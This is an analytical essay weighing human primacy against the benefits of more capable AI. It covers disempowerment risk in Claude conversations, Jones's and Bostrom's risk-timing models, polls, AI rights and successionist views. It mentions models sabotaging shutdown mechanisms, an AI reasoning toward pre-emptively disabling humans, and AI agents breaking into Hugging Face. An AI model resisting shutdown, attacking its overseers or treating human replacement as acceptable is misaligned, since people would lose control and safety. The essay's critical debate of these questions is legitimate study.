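Most people who hand decisions to AI want help, whereas a general may do so because he fears losing a war. Someone with a confusing tax bill or a worrying rash can get an answer in seconds, when she once would have spent an afternoon finding it or paid a fee. A more capable AI would usually give her a better answer. Nearly everyone is a user or a patient at some point, so premise 3 is doubtful if faster progress is worth more to them than human primacy.

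### One task at a time

A voter who faces 20 local ballot measures can ask an AI which ones fit her views. This saves her an evening and may reflect her values better than guessing. Her single ballot hardly affects the result, so she gains little by reading the measures herself. But if ten million voters ask the same AI, a slight slant in its answers could decide the election, and campaigners would lobby the company that trains it instead of persuading voters. Voters as a group would lose influence even though each of them chose sensibly. This is a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players, and nobody could enforce a promise to go back to reading the measures.

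Skill can fade in the same way. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the drop.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is no worse off because they have satellite navigation. Under human primacy, people's tools also count as part of their capability. The loss becomes serious when people need the skill to check the tool. For example, a doctor who can no longer spot growths can't tell when the AI has missed one.

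### What Claude's users asked for

Sharma and colleagues studied whether AI also weakens people's control over their own lives. They analysed 1.5 million user conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. The AI might distort a user's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are spying on her. It might replace her value judgements, as when she asks whether her partner is a bad person and takes the answer as final. Or it might take over her actions, as when she sends a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it. One AI model discarded conversations irrelevant to these risks, such as most coding help, and a stronger one graded the rest. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's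 own summary of the study.

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted picture of reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Replaced value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions taken over | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily in the first category alone. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

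These figures count risky conversations, not harmed people. Only 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then written things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

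Claude seldom pushed anyone into this. Users asked what they should do or say and usually accepted the answer. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the advice against their own values, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because expressions of regret were among the signs that the researchers used to identify such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

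A company that trained its AI only to win good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to score up to 32 possible answers to each of 360 invented prompts. The highest-scoring answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers chosen at random, which suggests that this kind of training neither causes the problem nor fixes it.

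Anthropic ran the study on its own product, with its own models as judges, and outsiders can't reread the private conversations to check. It has an obvious interest in a low number, but it also published the unflattering finding that the share of risky conversations among those users rated rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in the kind of conversation people rate. The AI judge came within one grade of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that is not a demanding test on a four-grade scale. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether someone who asks for a script every week eventually becomes unable to write her own.

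The ratings are the hardest result to reconcile with the mutual-interest argument. A user who is happy to let AI decide probably doesn't feel she is giving up anything worth protecting. She may be right, since Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Convenience is a small benefit compared with what advanced AI might do for people who are poor or dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction such benefits would justify. In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1% figure.

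Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and 10% growth is worth more than that. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. Once it is worth ten times annual consumption, the risk from another year of AI cancels out the gain, and society should stop.

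How soon this happens depends on the curvature of the utility function, which converts consumption into a measure of how good life is. Under log utility, a common version, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If life today scores 6, consumption has to rise 55-fold for life to score 10. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction during that time.

The answer is very different in a more curved version, where life scores 7 − 1/c and c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Life still scores 6 today, but no amount of money can raise the score above 7. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk were 2% a year, society should not start under either version, because each year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while growth would add only 10%.

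In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. If humanity survives, the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or, in an extreme case, makes everyone infinitely rich at once. It may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The curvature of the utility function, γ, is 1 for log utility and 2 for the version with a ceiling of 7. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

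| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. Infinite wealth would raise life's score from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would deliver about half of that gain anyway. Jones finds the first row unappealing because when γ is 1 or less, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

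Longer lives change the answer because, in this model, extra years don't lose their value as extra money does. Someone whose life expectancy doubled could face a 50% chance of immediate death and still expect to live as long as before. Jones gives less weight to later years, so doubling lifespans justifies a risk of about 25%, not counting any extra wealth. People who doubt that more money would make them much happier may still have good reason to want advanced AI if it could cure them.

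People's incomes also affect how much risk they should accept. When γ is 2, Jones's first model implies that an average American should start the AI if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only about 0.8%. People who are already comfortable are therefore more likely to share an interest in caution.

Neither of Jones's models includes the option of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding a pause, and his corrected results show that pausing is best in some cases.

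### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers to take the danger seriously. He now describes disease and old age as the fatal condition, and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

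His calculation counts only people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, leaving everyone with a yearly chance of dying of about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, building it raises life expectancy when 1,400 × (1 − x) is greater than 40, which means x is below about 97%.

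Waiting could make the launch safer, so Bostrom is not recommending a 97% risk. But in his basic model about 2.5% of the people waiting die each year, which makes another year's delay worthwhile only if it improves the odds of success by more than about a fortieth. The table applies his formula to a launch that would carry a 50% risk today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
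|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is short if safety research is either very slow, because people would die while safety barely improved, or very fast, because the work would soon be done.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch but before they deploy it widely, because they could then test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects most of the easy gains to come within a year or so. A pause of a few months or years at that stage would therefore achieve more than the same pause today. In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development before the pause.

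He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries, and a government that enforced a ban might acquire dangerous powers over its citizens.

A late pause would be difficult because it would come when developers had the most to gain by carrying on. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for long without being overtaken. An AI can also do harm before anyone deploys it, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

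The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on a person's age and health. In an example with invented numbers, a 20-year-old has 60 years left without superintelligence and an 85-year-old has five. If a launch succeeds, either will live another 100 years. Launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would reduce that to 5%. The 20-year-old is sure to survive the wait, but the 85-year-old won't. The table gives the years each can expect to live.

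| Person | Never launch | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 80 | 105 |
| 85-year-old | 5 | 80 | 5 |

Waiting is best for the 20-year-old, but for the 85-year-old it is as bad as a permanent ban. The same would be true of a 20-year-old with a fatal illness. If the only alternative were never launching, the healthy 20-year-old should accept a risk of up to 40% and the 85-year-old up to 95%. For people who care only about their own remaining years, these figures support a delay for the young but not permanent human primacy for anyone.

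### What the calculations leave out

Bostrom's 97% break-even risk depends heavily on the assumption that people would live 1,400 years if AI succeeded. If success added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would also fall if people cared less about the distant future. At the 3% annual discount rate Bostrom sometimes uses, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk is 44%.

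Most people also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His adjustment for this is fairly mild and would lower the 97% only to about 93%. But under the same type of formula, someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double her remaining years would accept only about a 42% risk for the full 1,400 years.

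His basic model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's annual rate of 2.5% would be right only if people died at the same rate at every age. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, putting the real death rate in his formula raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. The answer should lie between the two, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they get older.

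Counting future generations makes a bigger difference. Among the eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, slightly more than would be lost in a year's delay. If another 100 billion people would be born as long as humanity survives, the same reduction saves a further billion. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out and says extinction would be a central concern if he included them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity as a whole might reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people who want to survive should accept more.

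When Jones gives future people more weight, the risk worth accepting for infinite wealth and doubled lifespans surprisingly rises from 30% to 91% (with γ at 2), because future people would live longer too. But this result assumes society must adopt the AI now or never. If it could wait a few decades for a safer version, nearly all future people would get the longer lives anyway, and fewer of them would lose the chance to exist.

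The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses to risk only his own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people without asking most of them. The 85-year-old in the example may be willing to take a 20% risk himself, but he can't take it without imposing it on his grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for family might roughly cancel out. That may be true of people's preferences, but it doesn't give any of them the right to decide for the others.

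People might also get many of the same benefits without superintelligence. If tool AI gave the 20-year-old 90 more years instead of 60, she should accept a risk of no more than 10% to get the full 100 years from superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting up to 50 years, since most people would live to see a safer launch.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions that he is 58, so Bostrom's basic calculation would give him more reason to hurry than most people. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper feared that people would quote the numbers and forget the assumptions. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters,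 and that he wanted to study one part of a complicated question at a time.

### What people say and what they do

Pollsters have asked Americans about the speed, safety and regulation of AI, but seldom about human primacy. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds wanted an "immediate pause" until developers had proved the technology safe, and only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". These answers strongly favour caution, but they don't amount to support for permanent human primacy, and neither do signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence.

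Another poll asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development until guardrails are in place and permanently ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds of American voters agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. Because the bill combines the two measures, we can't tell how many would have supported the ban alone.

Support for a ban looks weaker when people can choose another cautious policy. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between competing policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The institute concludes that most voters prefer measures to make AI safe over either an outright ban or no rules.

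The public has become more pessimistic about AI. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same about the average American. People who see more risk to society than to individuals may worry about AI's effect on the country but see less reason for any one person to avoid it.

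All these polls are American, and opinion elsewhere can be very different. In 2024 Ipsos found that 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States.

The clearest evidence about human control comes from medicine. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who they would want to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human, and 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. Most people don't want to leave the decision to the more capable party, even when their own health depends on it. But they may have assumed that a second opinion has no drawbacks. The managers in Ball's imaginary company also gave second opinions, until the delays cost the company more than catching mistakes saved it.

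People's use of AI looks less cautious. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of the stretches of work people gave its programming tool, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This figure reflects the most ambitious users, not typical ones.

People who use AI may still mean it when they tell pollsters they want it limited, because their own use is an individual choice and a limit would apply to everyone. Similarly, a commuter can drive to work every day and still vote for a tax on petrol, because giving up her own car would barely change the traffic. Young adults may be an example. CBS News (2026) found that they report using AI more than older people do, yet Gallup (2026) found that they had become especially sceptical of it over the past year. If so, unfamiliarity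 alone can't explain their scepticism.

But people can tell a pollster they support a pause in AI development without giving anything up, and some people would lose a great deal in a real pause. Pollsters could test that support harder by asking whether respondents would still favor a pause if it delayed a cure for their own illness, or their mother's, by ten years.

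## Whether people could fare better under more capable AI

A person waiting for a cure may not mind who finds it or who runs the world afterwards, and that attitude makes sense if people could live better under more capable machines. Some writers think a kind superintelligence would look after us better than we look after ourselves. Others expect law and trade to keep peace between people and machines, even if the machines don't care about us. A few deny that human interests should decide the matter.

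### A benevolent guardian

Humans have been the most capable actors throughout recorded history, yet about 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, most of them from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. People mostly knew what to do but couldn't agree to do it or didn't care enough. An aligned superintelligence with authority over budgets and armies might do much better with the same money.

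Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how much people might gain from powerful AI. He thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, preventing or curing nearly all infectious diseases and most cancers, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. In his "dream scenario", the economies of poor countries would grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times as large after ten years. Half of that growth would come from new technology and half from better economic decisions made with AI's help.

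None of this requires AI to govern anyone, and Amodei opposes government by AI. In the post that Zvi reproduces, he says the essay treats AI as an aid that could help citizens resolve conflicts and find common ground. But he was least confident about the problems for which people might want a guardian. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace and democracy as he expected it to favour health. A tool can design a malaria vaccine, but it can't make a government deliver the vaccine or end a war that keeps clinics closed, whereas a superintelligence with authority over governments could.

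Many people would also have little control to lose. A farmer under a dictatorship doesn't choose his rulers, and he might reasonably prefer an AI ruler that was competent and cared about him.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that people might live safely with machines more intelligent than they are. He said that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He thought most AIs with these instincts would not want to lose them, because they would not want us to die. He did not know how to build such instincts, and he offered the idea as a way to survive superintelligence, not as a reason to want it. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with him at the same conference and called for AI that preserves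 human dignity and agency.

The relationship between a mother and her baby shows that a stronger party can care deeply about a weaker one, but the baby only influences its mother and doesn't control her. Its crying can get her out of bed, yet she decides what it eats, where it lives and who may hold it. Relatives, doctors and courts may also step in if she neglects it. Babies eventually outgrow their dependence, whereas people would depend on the AI permanently unless they enhanced themselves.

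### Kindness and domination

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* that even a perfectly kind superintelligence would be a disaster. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree, or dominated, if someone else could interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do.

A tenant might have a kind landlord who has never evicted anyone but can evict her whenever he likes. She still thinks twice before complaining about the damp, and she laughs at his jokes. Another tenant might have a rude landlord but a ten-year lease that a court will enforce. He fines her for keeping a dog, as the lease allows, and she tells him what she thinks of him. Only the kind landlord dominates his tenant, even though the rude one interferes more. The kind landlord's kindness affects how he uses his power, but it gives his tenant no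 way to resist him if he changes.

Sparrow applies this to superintelligence. He argues that a machine that could overrule any human choice, and that nobody could stop, would dominate people however well it treated them, just as good owners dominate their pets. He concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.

Sparrow's argument is strongest when the machine's kindness is uncertain, because people would then have to keep its goodwill, as the tenant does with her landlord. If engineers could guarantee its kindness permanently, nobody would need to flatter or fear it. People would still have a lower status than the machine, and he thinks this matters in itself. But a parent whose child would die of malaria without the machine's help may well think status matters less than the child's life.

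Another objection is that people already depend on institutions they can't control. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for about 350 million people, and changing its mandate requires every EU member state to agree. A shopkeeper in Lisbon has no real power over the bank, but few people would call her its slave. Pettit can answer that the bank has to follow a published mandate, courts can review its decisions, and its president must leave after eight years. These checks force it to consider people's interests whether or not its officials are kind.

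In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson took the objection further, pointing out that enough of your neighbours acting together could always overpower you, whatever the law says, so nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense. This is a serious problem for the theory, but it matters less for Sparrow's use of it, because a single superintelligence could act without anyone's agreement, while your neighbours would have to persuade one another first, and some would refuse or warn you.

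People may not be able to put a superintelligence under the same kind of checks as a central bank, as OpenAI concedes in its proposal for limits on superintelligence. If people could still overrule or replace it, it would be more like a civil servant than a guardian. Examples of trusted institutions therefore support putting AI under human control, but they are weak evidence for giving it power that nobody can take back.

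Human dictators eventually die. Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and Spaniards held free elections less than two years later. A superintelligence need not die, so anyone who preferred its rule to a dictator's would be choosing for their grandchildren too. John Stuart Mill raised a different worry about good despots in 1861. He expected people whose ruler managed everything for them to become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs. Some users happily accept scripts from Claude for difficult conversations, which suggests that he may have been right.

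The guardian view rejects premise 2, that people's interests are secure only while people are the most capable actors. Sparrow can defend the premise by counting freedom from domination as one of those interests, since no guardian could then secure them all. But someone who would give up that freedom to save her child's life can accept this definition of people's interests and still choose to live under a guardian.

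### Peace through law and trade

People might fare well under more capable AI even if it doesn't care about them. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that sharing values with robots matters less than sharing laws that keep the peace. People already do business with strangers who don't share their religion or politics, and they rely on courts instead of affection. Hanson has also compared future humans to retirees, who own property in an economy run by younger and more productive workers. The workers could jointly rob the retirees, but they depend on the same property law to protect themselves from one another.

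Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, make a more detailed case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider an AI that has different goals from ours and can plan well enough to threaten us. People will want to switch it off or retrain it, which gives it a reason to disable them first. People who realise this have even more reason to act before it does. This creates another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack although both would prefer peace.

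A promise not to switch the AI off wouldn't solve the problem, because people would gain nothing by keeping it and the AI would have little reason to believe it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell its work in small deals, each giving both sides something to lose by fighting. The AI would also need to keep what it earned, or it would have no reason to trade. This case for rights doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, because its purpose is to protect people.

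Rights could give an AI less reason to attack humanity by making peace worth more to it. Suppose, for illustration, that victory is worth 100 to the AI and defeat is worth 0. If the AI has no rights, its owners take everything it earns and may retrain it at any time, so peace is worth only 10. It would then do better to attack if its chance of winning is above 10%. If rights make peace worth 40, that threshold rises to 40%. Trade can raise it further by making victory less attractive. If the AI relied on people for electricity and repairs, so that war would cut the value of victory to 75, it would need a better than 53% chance.

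### When one side is much stronger

On the same numbers, the bargain is fragile because rights prevent an attack only when the AI's chance of winning is between 10% and 53%. Below that range the AI won't attack even without rights, and above it rights aren't enough to stop it. The upper limit falls back towards 40% as machines take over supplying electricity and repairs. An AI that was 90% sure of winning would accept peace only on terms worth 90, which means giving it nearly everything.

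Rights could also make an AI more likely to win a conflict with humans. An AI with a bank account can rent computers, hire lawyers and pay people to help it. If these advantages raised its chance of winning from 15% to 60%, granting it rights would have made human defeat probable when the risk had been manageable.

In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would not owe them justice and they could not claim property rights against us. In his view, rules of justice arise between parties who can hurt or help each other. People facing a superintelligence would be in the same position as these creatures and would have to hope for its kindness.

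Hanson's retirees have a further protection, because an economy of many competing machines would still need property law. The risk of being robbed next might deter a machine from helping to rob humans. But a legal system can work well for most people and still fail one easily identified group. In the 1820s, the Cherokee in the south-eastern United States had a written constitution and a newspaper, and they traded with the settlers around them. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began driving out about 16,000 people, thousands of whom died. The settlers wanted the Cherokee's land, which included a goldfield, more than the trade, and they kept trusting American property law because it still protected them.

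Even a lasting peace could leave people with little. Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth and increase their holdings by 20% a year, while people's wealth grows by 5%. AI systems would own half of all wealth in about 34 years, even if they honored every contract. People could slow this down by investing in the same businesses, but most of them also have to spend money on food and other necessities.

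It is unclear who would hold the rights. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood for today's AI would be unjustified and disastrous, and that the most advanced systems are a worse fit for it because they are swarm-like. If an AI signs a contract to pay someone, copies itself a thousand times and deletes the original, a court would have to decide which copy owes the money. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to stay in control.

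By contrast, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could reconcile AI rights with safety by balancing rights against one another and giving AI due process. A hearing before each shutdown would protect an AI from arbitrary deletion. But agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could do serious damage before a hearing ended, so people would sometimes have to switch the AI off first and hold the hearing later. An AI that expected this might again have a reason to act before people did.

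Hanson, Salib and Goldstein reject premise 1, that the most capable actors decide how conflicts of interest end, because they expect courts and contracts to settle those conflicts. They could be right about machines somewhat more capable than people, as long as people can still do serious damage or supply something valuable. But an AI that could easily win a war and needed nothing from anyone would have no selfish reason to obey a court.

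### Successors

The arguments for guardians and for legal rights are both meant to show that people would be all right. Derek Shiller, another philosopher, argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should be prepared to give way to artificial beings even if we would not be all right. He claims that we have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. People may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including the capacity for much better lives than ours. The planet's resources could then support those beings instead of future humans, so Shiller concludes that we should bring about our own extinction. This need not involve killing anyone, since a generation could have no children.

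For most people that would be a substantial loss. The argument also assumes that people could design these beings well, which is roughly the problem alignment researchers haven't solved. If they did solve it, people might not have to choose between humans and machines. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so successors who could live in space would give up very little energy by leaving the whole planet to us.

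Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expects people to be succeeded whether or not they agree to it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no government or common view that could settle the matter, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent actors will in time gain resources and power. His last claim is close to premise 1 of the mutual-interest argument, and his first denies premise 4, that people can agree to keep their position. If nobody can prevent succession, there is little point in resisting it, but this doesn't show that succession would be good. The Statement on Superintelligence also suggests that many people would like to try to prevent it.

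Sutton also questions whether it would be bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. In a talk quoted in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he asks his audience to consider this worst case and calls it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form of life should last forever. The same piece quotes a New York Times account of a conversation in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

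Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes the charge of speciesism more carefully. Some advocates of delaying AI argue that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth almost any delay, because extinction would destroy all the value of the distant future. Barnett replies that an asteroid would do this because it would leave nobody behind, whereas an AI takeover would leave a civilisation of machines whose lives might also be worth living. He agrees that killing everyone alive today would be a moral disaster, but he thinks the claim that the whole future would be lost often rests on an unstated preference for our own species.

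Suppose a delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. If a machine civilisation would be worth nothing, the delay saves 1% of the future's value on average. If it would be worth 90% as much as a human one, the delay saves only 0.1%. If it would be worth more than a human one, the delay makes the future worse on average. Barnett says we know too little about such a civilisation to assume it would be worth less than ours, so we should suspend judgement.

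Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, think we do know enough. They say they care about minds of every kind, including ones nothing like ours, and expect a superintelligence built in haste to care about none of them. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, because most possible goals don't involve that. It would also have a reason to take all the resources it could, which would prevent any other civilisation from developing nearby. Soares imagines an AI that kills everyone and then fills galaxies with elaborate, never-repeated puppet shows that no one watches.

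This is a good answer to Sutton and Page, who seem to assume that whatever wins will be worth having. It is less decisive against Barnett. Yudkowsky and Soares infer what a superintelligence would want from how loosely training shapes an AI's goals, and nobody has been able to test that inference on a superintelligence. An AI trained on centuries of human writing might pick up some of our concern for others. Still, this uncertainty is a reason to wait if we can choose to build successors after we understand what they would value.

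Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build superintelligence someday, so they don't defend permanent human primacy. They also call a future locked into today's human values dystopian. They disagree with Shiller less about whether humans may ever step aside than about how much people should know first.

### Human chauvinism

Dean Ball's reply rests on human history, not on what the machines would be like. In his Harvard lecture, as The Harvard Salient reports it, he argued that humans built society and civilisation, and that this justifies our continued control over world events. He said AI systems may "join that conversation", but they must recognise that it is a human conversation. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". His team at OpenAI has adopted a version of it. *Introducing AI Futures* lists among the team's principles that human institutions should retain primacy in directing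 world affairs.

The appeal to history is weaker than it sounds. People who are now dead built most of civilisation, and we merely inherited it. An AI trained on their books could also count as an heir. A critic in The Harvard Salient objects that Ball values human activity only because it is human. The critic thinks a defence of human primacy should rest on our capacity for freedom and virtue, which AI should help us develop. But our claim would then depend on our being better than machines, which might turn out to be freer and more virtuous than we are.

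Ball could answer that people don't need to earn the right to govern their own affairs. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued similarly in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who had good reasons, from their own point of view, for taking charge of humanity or getting rid of it. He thought the only question left for humans would then be which side they were on. Similarly, a parent who saves her own child from a fire before saving a cleverer one doesn't need to prove that her child is more valuable.

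This kind of loyalty seems reasonable within limits. The parent may save her own child first, but she may not burn down a neighbour's house to keep her child warm. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, chauvinism might allow us to refuse them power over us, but it would not allow us to treat them however we liked.

### What people might owe AI systems

Nobody knows whether any AI system has such interests. The constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude says the company isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count for their own sake. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) calls AI systems "internally hollow" and says they do not feel, experience or suffer. Claude's own remarks can't settle the question, because it learned to talk about itself partly from the constitution, and a model trained to deny having feelings would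 presumably deny them.

AI systems might not need consciousness to have moral standing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers systems that by definition have no experiences, and cites several philosophers who think such systems could still have moral standing, for instance because they have complex enough preferences and goals. If these philosophers are right, the capable and independent agents that companies want to build are among the most likely candidates.

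In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill as expecting that, a few years after the first artificial moral patients appear, their collective interests would outweigh those of all humans. If 100 billion AI systems each counted for a tenth as much as a person, together they would count for more than the eight billion people alive. MacAskill's claim doesn't by itself mean that AI should rule, since a being can have interests without a right to govern. But if he is right, anyone who adds up interests impartially would have to put the AI systems' collective interests ahead of ours when the two conflicted.

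Suleyman calls such an outcome unacceptable and thinks that training AI to believe it may have rights would make it harder to control. He cites experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time. The highest rate came from xAI's Grok 4, not Anthropic's Claude, so these experiments are weak evidence that Anthropic's approach is to blame. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that states resembling welfare affect how an AI behaves whether or not they matter morally, which would give safety researchers a reason to study them. But protecting an AI's welfare can also interfere with testing it, because many safety tests deceive a model about its situation, which would be hard to justify if the model had interests.

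If AI systems have moral claims, Sparrow's argument against kind masters also applies to human primacy. A company can copy, retrain or delete a model whenever it likes, so by Pettit's definition it would dominate the model, even if it treated the model kindly. People can't consistently say that benevolence is never enough for them but is enough for AI systems.

### Neutralization

Developers could avoid this conflict by not building machines with moral claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Suleyman wrote in November 2026 that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for all AI development to stop until developers could design it out. Late in 2026 the Center for AI Safety went further with a paper that, as Zvi describes it, wanted developers to "neutralize" AI systems by removing anything that might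 support a claim that they deserve rights.

Zvi thinks the many hostile reactions to the paper were deserved. He objects that the changes would badly damage capabilities and alignment and would set AI systems against the people altering them. These objections apply even for readers who see nothing wrong with making the changes. He says anyone who doesn't want AI worthy of rights should consider either not building it or using a different design.

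Separately from the Center for AI Safety, Hoel proposes such a design in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Introducing*. His "qualiaphobic" AI would be built so that no serious theory of consciousness counts it as conscious. Developers might remove features that a theory treats as signs of consciousness, or make a system more like a lookup table, which matches each question to a stored answer. Hoel hopes this would leave humans as the only moral patients.

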